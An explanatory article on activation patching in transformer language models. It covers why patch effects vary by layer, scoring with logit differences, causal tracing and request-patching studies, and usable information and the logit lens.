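# Why the layer matters when patching a language model, and how much processing it takes to extract information

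## What patching is and what the claim about later layers says

Patching is a technique for finding out which internal states of a neural network its output depends on. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves an intermediate vector, then runs it on a second input and replaces a vector in that run with the saved one. If the second output shifts toward the first, the saved vector contained something that accounts for the difference between the two. Researchers also call the method activation patching, causal tracing or interchange intervention. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and is used mostly on large language models.

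A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often several dozen, and the same patch can leave the output untouched at one layer and flip it at another. Part of the pattern that patches work better in later layers is true by construction, though a common and plausible explanation is that a state has to go through many transformations before the information in it becomes usable. Identifying that part requires some knowledge of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

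### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers.

These vectors pass through the layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. *h*(*i*, ℓ) stands for the hidden state, the vector at position *i* after layer ℓ. With *h*′ for the halfway point inside a layer, the update is:

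*h*′(*i*, ℓ) = *h*(*i*, ℓ−1) + attention output, computed from *h*(1, ℓ−1) up to *h*(*i*, ℓ−1)

*h*(*i*, ℓ) = *h*′(*i*, ℓ) + MLP output, computed from *h*′(*i*, ℓ) alone

(Both parts also rescale their input first, a step called normalization.) A hidden state is the token's embedding plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added at that position so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless some later layer adds its negative, so an early contribution can reach the output unchanged. Later layers may rework what an early layer added, but the architecture doesn't require it, so the comparison to raw material passing through a line of machines that each rework it is somewhat inaccurate.

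Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each layer has multiple attention heads that run in parallel. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from that position and from every earlier one. It turns the matches into weights and uses them to sum a third set of vectors, the values. In "The Colosseum is in", the state at "in" can therefore take in information from "Colosseum", while the state at "Colosseum" contains nothing about the words that follow. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that what is computed at one token in layer ℓ reaches later tokens only at layer ℓ+1 or above. A fact that the MLP at "Colosseum" adds at layer 10 cannot show up at "in" before layer 11.

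After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns each hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This happens at every position, but the continuation of the prompt comes from the final position. Anything about the Colosseum that influences the answer must therefore have reached that position through attention in some layer. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can only predict from the current token, so after "in" it would make the same guesses whatever the landmark.

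### The choices that define a patch

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard experiment as three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose answer is "Paris", and the researcher stores its internal states. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is "Rome". In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one of its internal states with the corresponding state from the clean run.

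In this direction, the experiment tests whether the inserted state is enough to bring "Paris" back. A researcher can also insert a Colosseum state into the Eiffel Tower run, which tests whether the model needs the original state to answer "Paris". A state can be enough without being needed, for example when two places in the network hold the same information and the model can use either one.

Written out in full, a patch takes seven choices: the prompt, layer and position that the state comes from, the prompt, layer and position that it goes into, and what exactly the patch replaces. The standard experiment settles several of these by default, since it uses the same layer and the same position on both sides. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, drop the defaults. In their notation a patch is

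*h̄*(*i*\*, ℓ\*) ← *f*(*h*(*i*, ℓ))

where *h*(*i*, ℓ) is the state at position *i* and source layer ℓ of the source prompt, and *h̄*(*i*\*, ℓ\*) is the state that it overwrites, at position *i*\* and target layer ℓ\* of the target prompt. The function *f* is an optional conversion, and often does nothing. The target prompt can be an entirely different text, and it can even run through a different model. Direct readouts fit the scheme too. Applying the unembedding to a state from layer 10 amounts to a patch from layer 10 straight into the last layer, with no layers left to run.

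As for what the patch replaces, the options run from coarse to fine. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) lists five places to intervene within a single layer: the residual stream before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP, plus the separate outputs of the attention part and the MLP. Gandikota and colleagues go down to the queries, keys and values of single heads. A query patch changes what a head looks for, a key patch changes what it compares the query with, and a value patch changes what it brings back. Finest of all is a patch along one direction. If *u* is a vector of length 1, the new state is

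*h*(new) = *h*(target) + (*u*·*h*(source) − *u*·*h*(target)) *u*

so the state takes its component along *u* from the source run and keeps everything else.

Comparisons between layers depend on whether the patch replaces a whole state or a single component's output. A whole-state patch after layer 8 carries over the sum of the embedding and 16 additions, one from attention and one from the MLP in each layer. After layer 24, it carries over the embedding and 48 additions, and this difference in size probably affects the results. A patch of one MLP's output replaces a single term of the sum at any depth.

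A patch can also cover several layers or positions at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) patches a layer together with all the layers after it, to keep later layers from suppressing the signal. This is a reasonable way to test whether a state matters at all, but it removes the processing whose role is in question. Patching whole states at all positions in one layer can't show which layer matters, because every later layer then receives exactly what it received in the source run, and the model gives the source answer whichever layer the researcher picked.

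Papers number layers differently. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, counts a layer by its output. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) patches a layer's input, so its patch "at layer 17" is one layer earlier than Yan's would be. This difference hardly matters for broad trends, but it does matter for claims about a sharp boundary.

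### Scoring a patch

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference as a measure: the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer, here logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). The patching effect is the share of the gap between the two ordinary runs that the patch closes:

effect = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 4, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 1. The effect is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's logit difference. The effect can also be below 0 or above 1.

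A logit difference of 4 makes "Paris" about 55 times as likely as "Rome", a difference of −2 makes "Rome" about 7 times as likely as "Paris", and a difference of 1 makes "Paris" about 2.7 times as likely as "Rome". The half-successful patch, with a difference of 1, has therefore already reversed the model's preference. A measure that only checks which city is more likely would jump from failure to success when the logit difference passes 0, at an effect of one third. Yan's measure is also all-or-nothing, since a patch on an addition problem succeeds only if the patched run outputs the source prompt's sum exactly. Such a measure can make a gradual change over ten layers look sudden, so two studies may report different layers where patching starts to work even if the model behaves the same way in both.

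A patch that only damages the run can also score one third. If the inserted state carries no information about the Eiffel Tower but disrupts the run until both cities have equal logits, the difference rises from −2 to 0 and the formula gives 0.33. For small and moderate effects, it helps to check the two logits separately to see whether "Paris" rose or "Rome" only fell.

### What has to happen at the first and last layers

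Take a model with 32 layers, like Llama-3-8B, which Yan uses. Let layer 0 be the embedding and layer 32 the state just before the final normalization and unembedding. For simplicity, treat each landmark as one token, so the two prompts differ at a single position.

Patching the whole state at the final position after layer 32 makes the patched run produce the same logits as the source run, so the effect is 1. Only the final normalization and the unembedding remain, and at that position both depend only on the patched vector. This would happen even with an unrelated source prompt. If the source were a line from a cookbook, the model would continue the cookbook. Patching the whole state at the landmark after layer 32 doesn't change the answer, because no attention remains to carry the patched state to the final position.

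Patching the landmark at layer 0 swaps one embedding for another, which is the same as changing the token in the prompt. The patched run becomes the clean run, so the effect is again 1. Patching the final position at layer 0 has an effect of 0, because both prompts have the token "in" there and the patch replaces a vector with an identical one.

| Position of the patch | At layer 0 | After layer 32 |
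|---|---|---|
| Landmark token | 1 | 0 |
| Final token | 0 | 1 |

None of these four numbers depends on what the model has learned. An untrained network with random weights would give the same table, provided its two ordinary runs had different logit differences. Across the layers, the effect of patching the final position has to rise from 0 to 1, and the effect of patching the landmark has to fall from 1 to 0. Whether later layers seem better therefore depends on which position is patched. The informative part is where each curve rises or falls, and how steeply.

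Layers near either end of the network share much of this built-in behavior. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) notes that patching early layers at the positions where two prompts differ comes close to replacing the differing input itself. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes patching the whole state beyond a certain layer as equivalent to hard-coding the source prompt's output. A high score near the end of the network may therefore show only that the model had already finished computing its answer.

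### The claim and the hypothesis behind it

The claim is that patches work better in later layers. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) argue for a version of this claim in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They take a word with two meanings, such as "bank", swap its hidden state between two sentences at the same layer, and let all later layers run. They conclude that the late-layer states determine the output.

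The claim usually comes with the hypothesis that a state needs many transformations before it is interpretable. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the unembedding to intermediate states (a method now known as the logit lens) and described a general trend from "nonsense / not interpretable" in early layers to "better guesses" in later ones. To explain its own patching results, the post *recall and regurgitation in gpt2* suggests that GPT2-XL may build up the meaning of its input tokens gradually over many layers.

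A hidden state can be "interpretable" to a person looking at the top-scoring words, to a small classifier trained on hidden states, or to the rest of the model. A state that yields nonsense through the unembedding may still be good input for the next layer. The usable information in a state is the amount that a reader of limited power can extract from it, so it depends on the reader as well as the state.

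A bigger problem is that "later" can refer to the source layer, which determines how much processing the state has had, or the target layer, which determines how much it will still get. If the source layer is *s*, the target layer is *t* and the model has *L* layers, then *s* layers run to produce the state and *L* − *t* layers run after the patch inserts it. In a same-layer swap, *s* and *t* are equal, so moving up one layer adds a layer of processing before the patch and removes one after it. If the effect grows as the swap moves up, the reason may be the extra processing before the patch or the smaller number of layers left to interfere after it. A same-layer sweep can't separate these explanations, however many prompts it uses.

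Separating them takes patches between different layers. With 32 layers, four combinations are enough to lay out the comparison:

| Source layer | Target layer | Layers before | Layers remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| 24 | 8 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 8 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

A same-layer study compares 8 → 8 with 24 → 24, which changes both the amount of processing before the patch and the number of layers remaining after it. Comparing 8 → 8 with 24 → 8 is much closer to the hypothesis, because it varies only the processing beforehand and keeps 24 layers remaining. Comparing 8 → 8 with 8 → 24 varies only the number of layers remaining. The layer counts are upper limits on useful work, since a given layer may add nothing relevant at the position in question.

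The remaining layers can also supply information that the state never contained. Suppose a patch at the landmark after layer 5 makes the model answer "Paris". The state may hold only the identity of the tower, with a later layer supplying the city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state that a successful patch shows that the rest of the computation can decode the information from the state, but does not guarantee that the state stored all of it. If later layers supply the city, the decisive transformations come after the patch, and a hypothesis about preparation before the patch would miss them. The claim also runs against the rule of thumb in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) that patching into later target layers is generally less useful.

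Several other effects can produce the same curves. The state may already contain the answer, so a late patch only copies it. The information may have moved to another token, so the patch misses it. Two layers may use different formats, which would make a state from layer 24 poor input at layer 8 however much information it contains. Later layers may undo the change, which is called self-repair. Or too few layers may remain to turn the inserted information into an answer.

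## Swapping hidden states between two prompts at the same layer

When the source and target layers are the same, patching the final position has more effect in later layers, while patching the subject token has less. The first and last layers determine only where these trends start and end. Experiments on the layers in between show that the two trends are linked, because the subject token loses its effect once attention has carried the information to later tokens.

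### Ambiguous words

One of the clearest rising curves comes from the August 2026 study of ambiguous words by Scott and colleagues. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B on pairs of sentences with the same homonym, a word with two unrelated meanings, at the same position, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". They swapped the homonym's hidden state between the two sentences at every layer and in both directions, using 66 to 86 pairs per model. Their main score is the share of the ten most likely next tokens in the patched run that are also among the ten most likely for the sentence the state came from.

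| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 0.34 (layers 0–3) | 0.77–0.79 (4–8) | 0.96–0.97 (9–11) |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 0.28–0.34 (0–6) | 0.73–0.78 (7–16) | 0.95–0.96 (17–27) |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | 0.23–0.24 (0–14) | 0.66–0.69 (15–48) | 0.95 (49–63) |

Words like "mouse", whose newer meaning grew out of the older one, gave nearly the same curve, a little lower in the middle layers.

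The late values follow largely from where the study measures the prediction. Scott and colleagues don't state where that is, but an overlap of 0.95 means they must read it at "bank" itself, as the model's guess about the next word. If they read it at the end of the sentence, a swap at "bank" in the last layers would do almost nothing, because hardly any attention layers would remain to carry the new state forward. The prediction is therefore read at the swapped token, which is the same word in both sentences. As with "in" in the Colosseum example, the curve has to climb from no effect to a complete one, whatever the model does in between.

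The early-layer values are close to what no effect would produce. Scott and colleagues only included pairs whose top-ten lists overlapped by less than 0.4 before any swap, so an overlap of 0.3 may have been there from the start. Their second measure also shows little effect in early layers. It divides the distance between the patched and unpatched predictions by the distance between the patched prediction and the source's. For homonyms in GPT-2 Small, its median is 0.11 to 0.14 in early layers, 22 to 25 in middle layers and 820 to 1,033 in late ones. The last increase is not very informative, because the denominator goes to zero as the patched prediction approaches the source's, so the ratio grows without limit near the end of any network.

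The middle layers are the most informative. By layers 4 to 8 of GPT-2 Small, swapping the state at "bank" transfers most of what distinguishes the two contexts, and in Llama-3.2-3B the overlap averages 0.95 from layer 17 of 28 onward. The incomplete transfer in the middle layers is hard to interpret as unfinished processing, because the layers after the swap can still attend to "The local" in the target sentence and pull the prediction back toward money.

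It is also unclear how much of the transfer is about meaning. The paper gives the example pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", but the state at "bank" depends only on the text up to that word, so it is identical in both prompts at every layer. Requiring the two predictions to differ should have removed such pairs. Many of the remaining pairs differ in grammar as well as meaning, such as "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards". A model would expect different words after "broke her arm" than after "decided to arm" even if it did not represent the two meanings of "arm".

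Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the swap curve depends little on how processing is distributed across a model's layers. Scott and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at one layer and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts disappeared from later layers. In GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-32B, the damage to the predictions was nearly total for early layers and dropped steeply for later ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, it stayed at 95 to 100 percent at every depth. The three models' swap curves still look almost the same, as one would expect if the design of the swap experiment determines much of their shape.

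### Causal tracing and its two sites

The idea of an early and a late site comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They used a method called causal tracing to test which hidden states a model needs to recall a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran it on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, using 1,000 factual statements.

The procedure has the same clean, corrupted and patched runs as the standard experiment, but it uses noise instead of a second prompt. The clean prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the answer is "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, "The Space Needle", with a spread three times that of the embeddings themselves. The noise obscures which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the patched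 run, they keep the noise but restore the clean hidden state at one token and one layer. If the probability recovers, that state was enough to bring back part of the fact. Repeating the patched run for each token and layer maps this effect across the whole network.

Two differences summarize the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. The early site is at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 points, a little under half, with the peak at layer 15. The late site, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising, is at the final position in the last layers. Restoring the state there after the very last layer must recover all 18.6 points.

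Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of the MLPs and of attention separately. Restoring a single output had little effect, so they restored windows of ten neighboring layers. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. At the final position, attention mattered more. This fits the idea that MLPs add facts about the subject at its last token and attention then brings them to the final position. The researchers later edited the weights of the MLPs at the early site to change individual facts.

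The early site peaks at layer 15 rather than layer 0 partly because the noise covers the whole name. Restoring the embedding of "Needle" alone leaves "Space" corrupted, and the state at the last subject token becomes more useful once attention has brought in the rest of the name. The later peak therefore doesn't by itself show that the subject's state has to develop first. Some individual cases also differ from the average. For "Madame de Montesson", the decisive token was "Madame", and in a few other cases the last subject token had almost no effect or a slightly negative one. The early site seems unlikely to be an artifact of the last subject token also being the last noisy one, because it stayed where it was when Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject.

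*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the tracing in four models. Two of them, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens and attend in both directions. All four models have an early site at the last subject token, where the MLPs contribute most, and a late site at the answer position, where attention contributes most. The paper treats the late site as expected, "because the prediction is read out there", and focuses on the early one.

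### The handover between tokens

Causal tracing compares a prompt with a damaged copy of itself, but swaps between two intact prompts show the same pattern. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) paired prompts like "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should continue with "linguist", with versions that had "actor" in place of "linguist". They swapped one hidden state at a time in OLMo-2-13B, at every layer and each of 14 token positions. Swaps worked at the subject of the first sentence in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

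Zhang and McCoy then rebuilt the patches without a second run of the model. They trained a simple encoder for each layer that represents a sentence as a sum of pairs, such as "linguist" with the role of subject, and changed the state by the difference between "actor as subject" and "linguist as subject". The map of effects from these artificial patches correlated with the original at 0.9998. Most positions probably have an effect near 0 at most layers under either method, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Still, the result suggests that a swap transfers little besides the subject's identity, and that depth mainly changes the token where this identity can still influence the answer.

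*How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that patches hidden states from one translation prompt into another in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. The source prompt asks for a translation of a word from German to Italian, and the target prompt asks for a translation of a different word from French to Chinese. Each prompt begins with a few solved examples. If the source word means "book" and the target word means "lemon", the patched run can produce either concept in Italian or Chinese, which gives four possible outcomes. The results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts.

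| Swapped token | Layers | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| Final position | 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| Final position | 17–31 | "book" in Italian |
| Word to translate | 0–15 | "book" in Chinese |
| Word to translate | 16–31 | "lemon" in Chinese |

Swapping the state at the final position starts to change the output language at layer 12 and the concept at about layer 16. Swaps at the word to translate change the concept only up to layer 15, just before swaps at the final position start to change it. For the word's token, Dumas and colleagues replaced the state at the chosen layer and all later ones, because the concept seems to reach the final position over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. They found the same behavior in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-70B.

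Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the state at the word represents a concept separably from its language. They averaged the states for one concept over source prompts with five different pairs of languages and inserted the average. The probability of the right concept in Chinese went up, which suggests that the two are separable, because averaging should otherwise have blurred the concept.

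### A request without its answer

In the translation task, a swap at the final position between layers 12 and 16 transfers the instruction to answer in Italian and leaves the content of the target prompt unchanged. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor found that this is a general pattern when a model has to look something up in its prompt. They built 15 datasets of such tasks, from questions about short stories to code, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

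Suppose the source prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while the target prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The researchers replace the target's hidden state at the final position with the source's state from the same layer. If the model still answers "Bob", the patch did nothing. "Valencia" means that the patch carried over the source answer, and "Paris" means that it carried over the question, which the model then applied to the target story.

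In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, swaps before layer 13 leave the target's own answer in place. At layers 15 and 16, the model answers the source's question from the target's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. Variengien and Winsor call this request patching. After layer 27, the model mostly gives the source's answer. Request patching worked in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task that they examined. They counted it as working if the mixed answer reached at least 70 percent of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers. The exceptions included an abstract pattern-copying task in large models.

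The transferred request doesn't seem to depend on the prompt's wording or layout, since a swap also works when the question comes before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. The layers after the patch also behave much as usual. Variengien and Winsor compared the patched run with an ordinary prompt that combines the second story with the first question, and the contributions and attention patterns of the late components differed by less than 12 percent. They also used the effect to defend against misleading text. A misleading passage in the prompt had cut Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5 percent, and patching in a request from a clean prompt raised it to 97.5 percent.

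How successful the middle-layer patch looks depends on which answer is scored. At layer 16, the patched state contains a question, and later layers retrieve the answer from whichever story is in the prompt. The state is therefore fully usable at layer 16 when scored on "Paris", the target story's answer. When scored only on "Valencia", the source story's answer, the patch fails completely at layer 16 and succeeds after layer 27, which makes the state look as if it needs another dozen layers to become usable. Between those layers, the final position picks up the source story's answer, after which the target story no longer matters.

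In Pythia-2.8b, the accuracy of request patching jumps from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor doubt that the model interprets a whole question in one layer. They think it does most of the interpretation at the question's tokens, over several layers, and that the jump occurs when attention moves the result to the final position.

### When the information moves, and when it stays

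If swap curves track the movement of information, they should vary with the task. *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2* compares GPT2-XL's processing of prompts that only require completing a stock phrase with its processing of prompts that require a fact about a subject. In both cases, attention moves the relevant information from earlier tokens to the last one, but the average layer where this happens differs.

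*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies a task where theory predicts where information should be after each layer. The models receive a list of up to 100 reshufflings of a few objects and must output the final order. One efficient method is to combine neighboring reshufflings in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that the number of reshufflings each hidden state covers doubles with every layer. With eight reshufflings at positions 0 to 7, the first one starts at position 0. It becomes part of the result at position 1 after one layer, at position 3 after two, and at position 7 after three, when position 7 holds the answer.

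Li and colleagues changed the first reshuffling and then restored the clean states of all tokens up to some position, at a single layer. If a model uses the doubling method, the restored stretch has to include position 1 after one layer, position 3 after two and position 7 after three, because the final answer depends on a token further along after each layer. Many of the trained models showed this pattern, in which the length of the stretch that no longer matters grows exponentially with depth. Others first computed, in their early layers, whether the result takes an odd or an even number of exchanges of two objects, and then computed the rest by doubling. In those models, restoring a stretch in the middle layers often brought back only part of the answer. Which method a model learned sometimes depended only on the order of its training data, so two models with the same architecture and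 task can have different curves.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested swaps in models completing rhyming couplets. The first line might end in "fright" in one run and "fear" in the other, and the score is the share of second lines that rhyme with the word from the run that supplied the hidden state. In Gemma-3-27B, swaps at the rhyme word work well in early layers and drop off around layer 30 of 62. Swaps at the line break start to work at about the same depth and peak at 0.63 at layer 33, though that score comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95 percent interval of 0.48 to 0.78. Ma and Rui traced most of the shift from the rhyme word to the line break to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30.

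None of the other models they tested did this, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In those models, swaps at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, and the rhyme word kept its influence. The line break differs from the final position in the earlier experiments because the rhyme comes several tokens later, and each of those tokens can attend to the rhyme word directly. The architecture therefore doesn't require swaps at the line break to have more effect at later layers.

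In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave a base model and its fine-tuned version identical prompts and swapped hidden states between them. The models had to judge negated statements about geography, a task that some base models do badly and their fine-tuned versions do well. The score is the share of this improvement that the base model gains when it receives the fine-tuned model's states.

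In OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the states at the statement's tokens transferred 22 percent of the improvement at layer 10, 82 percent at layer 12, 33 percent at layer 16 and nothing from layer 20 onward. The tokens after the statement transferred 37 percent at layer 12 and 97 percent at layer 16. The final position alone transferred most of the improvement only at layer 20, where its share was 89 percent. The share at the statement's tokens rises before it falls because the two runs start from the same words, so the difference has to build up from the changed weights before attention can pass it on. In Apertus, which also has 32 layers, the statement's tokens never transferred more than 23 percent, and the tokens after it transferred 96 percent by layer 10.

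### Why these curves cannot measure how much processing a state needs

In a same-layer swap, the inserted state goes through the same remaining layers as it would have in its own prompt, so a partly processed state is at no obvious disadvantage. If the final position already held a rough version of the question at layer 8 of Pythia-2.8b, the later layers should be able to finish processing it in the patched run as they do in the source run.

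When an early swap at the final position fails, the information may still be at another token, or the later layers may bring in so much from the target prompt that the inserted state no longer affects the output. Either explanation is more likely than a lack of preparation. A swap can also interfere with processing that depends on other tokens, because the inserted state is now surrounded by the wrong prompt. Moving the swap to a later layer may reduce the effect of this mismatch simply because fewer layers are left to attend to the surrounding tokens.

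The evidence against the hypothesis is even stronger at subject tokens. When the two prompts differ in a single token, swapping that token's hidden state at layer 0 has the full effect, even though the state has not yet passed through any layers. In this case, the state doesn't need many transformations before the patch. It could still need many in total, since the entire network processes the new token after an early swap. The same-layer curve would fit a model that needs all 32 layers to get from the Space Needle to Seattle or one that needs only five.

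The layer at which a swap works also doesn't show where the model did the relevant computation. Laubrock demonstrates this with a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Fine-tuning made the models worse at this on average, and from layer 14 onward, only the tokens after the text carried the difference between the base and fine-tuned versions. Laubrock also built hybrids, with the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. In Apertus, the first 8 fine-tuned layers were enough to remove the base model's ability to tell the texts apart, even though the 24 layers above them came from the base model. This hybrid did worse than the fine-tuned model, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that changes in the early layers caused a difference that swaps located in the upper half. As Laubrock notes about the negated statements, a swap at later tokens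 includes everything those tokens have gathered from the statement in the layers below, so it shows where the difference is at that depth, "not which computation produced it".

For the same reason, the rise in the ambiguous-word study can't be attributed to the extra processing that late states have had. Between layer 4 and layer 24 of Llama-3.2-3B, the state at "bank" gains information from the words before it, but the number of layers that could still change the prediction also falls by 20.

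## Reading a hidden state with little further processing

A direct readout applies a simple procedure, such as multiplying by one matrix, to a saved hidden state instead of inserting the state into another run. The model's remaining layers don't process the state, so a researcher can vary the source layer while keeping the later processing minimal. If readouts improve with depth, the shrinking number of remaining layers can't be the reason, though it could be in a same-layer swap.

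Readouts improve with depth. Whether early states therefore need more processing depends on how much the readout procedure can do, because a state that gives noise under one procedure can give a clear answer under another that is only slightly more complicated.

### Why depth cannot add information

The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, rules out the most literal version of the hypothesis. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. For any function *t*,

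*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

A transformer layer is a function that computes the full set of states at layer ℓ from the full set at layer ℓ−1, so the later set can't hold more information about any property of the prompt than the earlier one.

This is true even of facts that the prompt doesn't state. The embeddings of "The Colosseum is in" identify the landmark, and the landmark determines the city. Mutual information doesn't account for how much processing it takes to get from the landmark to the city. By this measure, the embeddings already contain all the information about the answer "Rome", and no prompt would need any processing.

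Attention can bring information into a position from earlier tokens, except at the first position, which has no earlier tokens to draw on. A readout at the final position may therefore improve with depth only because the information has arrived there.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) applied the data processing inequality to image classifiers. Whether a photo shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and no layer can add to what the pixels contain. Yet linear classifiers trained on deeper layers predicted the labels better. According to the paper, this is because the network's task is to put the answer into a form that its last layer, a linear classifier, can use. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) adds that the improvement with depth is smaller when the probe is more powerful, so part of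 it comes from the limits of the probe.

### Usable information

"Needs more processing" has to mean that a limited reader can't use the information yet. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. Let *V* be the set of prediction rules available to a reader. A rule *f* turns a state *x* into a probability *f*[*x*](*y*) for each possible value *y*, and it can also make a prediction without any state, written *f*[∅](*y*). Then

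*H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) that rules in *V* can approach

*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | ∅) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

The first quantity is the reader's remaining uncertainty when it has the state. The second, the usable information, is how much lower that uncertainty is than when the reader makes its best guess without the state. If *V* contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller *V*, processing the state can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no information in the usual sense, but it helps any reader that can't break the code.

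A small example shows how much one step of processing can matter. Let *a* and *b* be independent fair bits, and let *Y* be their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The reader is linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability. Without the state, its best guess is a 50 percent chance that *Y* is 1, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.

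Suppose the state is (*a*, *b*). The XOR is 1 half the time whatever the value of *a*, and the same goes for *b*. The answer depends on whether *a* and *b* differ, which a weighted sum can't express. The reader's best prediction is still 50 percent, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Now let an earlier step add the product, so that the state is (*a*, *b*, *ab*). A weighted sum now gives the answer exactly:

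| *a* | *b* | *ab* | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reader can make its predictions arbitrarily confident by subtracting ½ from this sum and multiplying the result by a large number. With a factor of 10, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.01 bits, and it approaches 0 as the factor grows, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because *a* and *b* determine *ab*.

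A readout can also fail when no such step is missing. Suppose a layer mixes the three numbers and stores *a* + *b*, *a* − *b* and *a* + *ab*. A linear reader fitted to the new state still gets 1 bit, because different weights can undo the mixing, but a reader that keeps its old weights fails. The mixed state contains the result of the computation that (*a*, *b*) lacks, only in a different format. In practice, we need to know whether an early layer of a language model lacks a computation or just uses a different format.

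### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens has no fitted parts. It applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix, *W*, to a state from any source layer:

softmax(*W* norm(*h*))

The logit lens can therefore fail just because the information is in a different format. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical network in which each layer first rotates its vectors. This network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 and keep all its information, but the logit lens would produce nonsense. Two things make such rotations less likely in real networks: each layer adds to the existing vector, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates, and training usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones.

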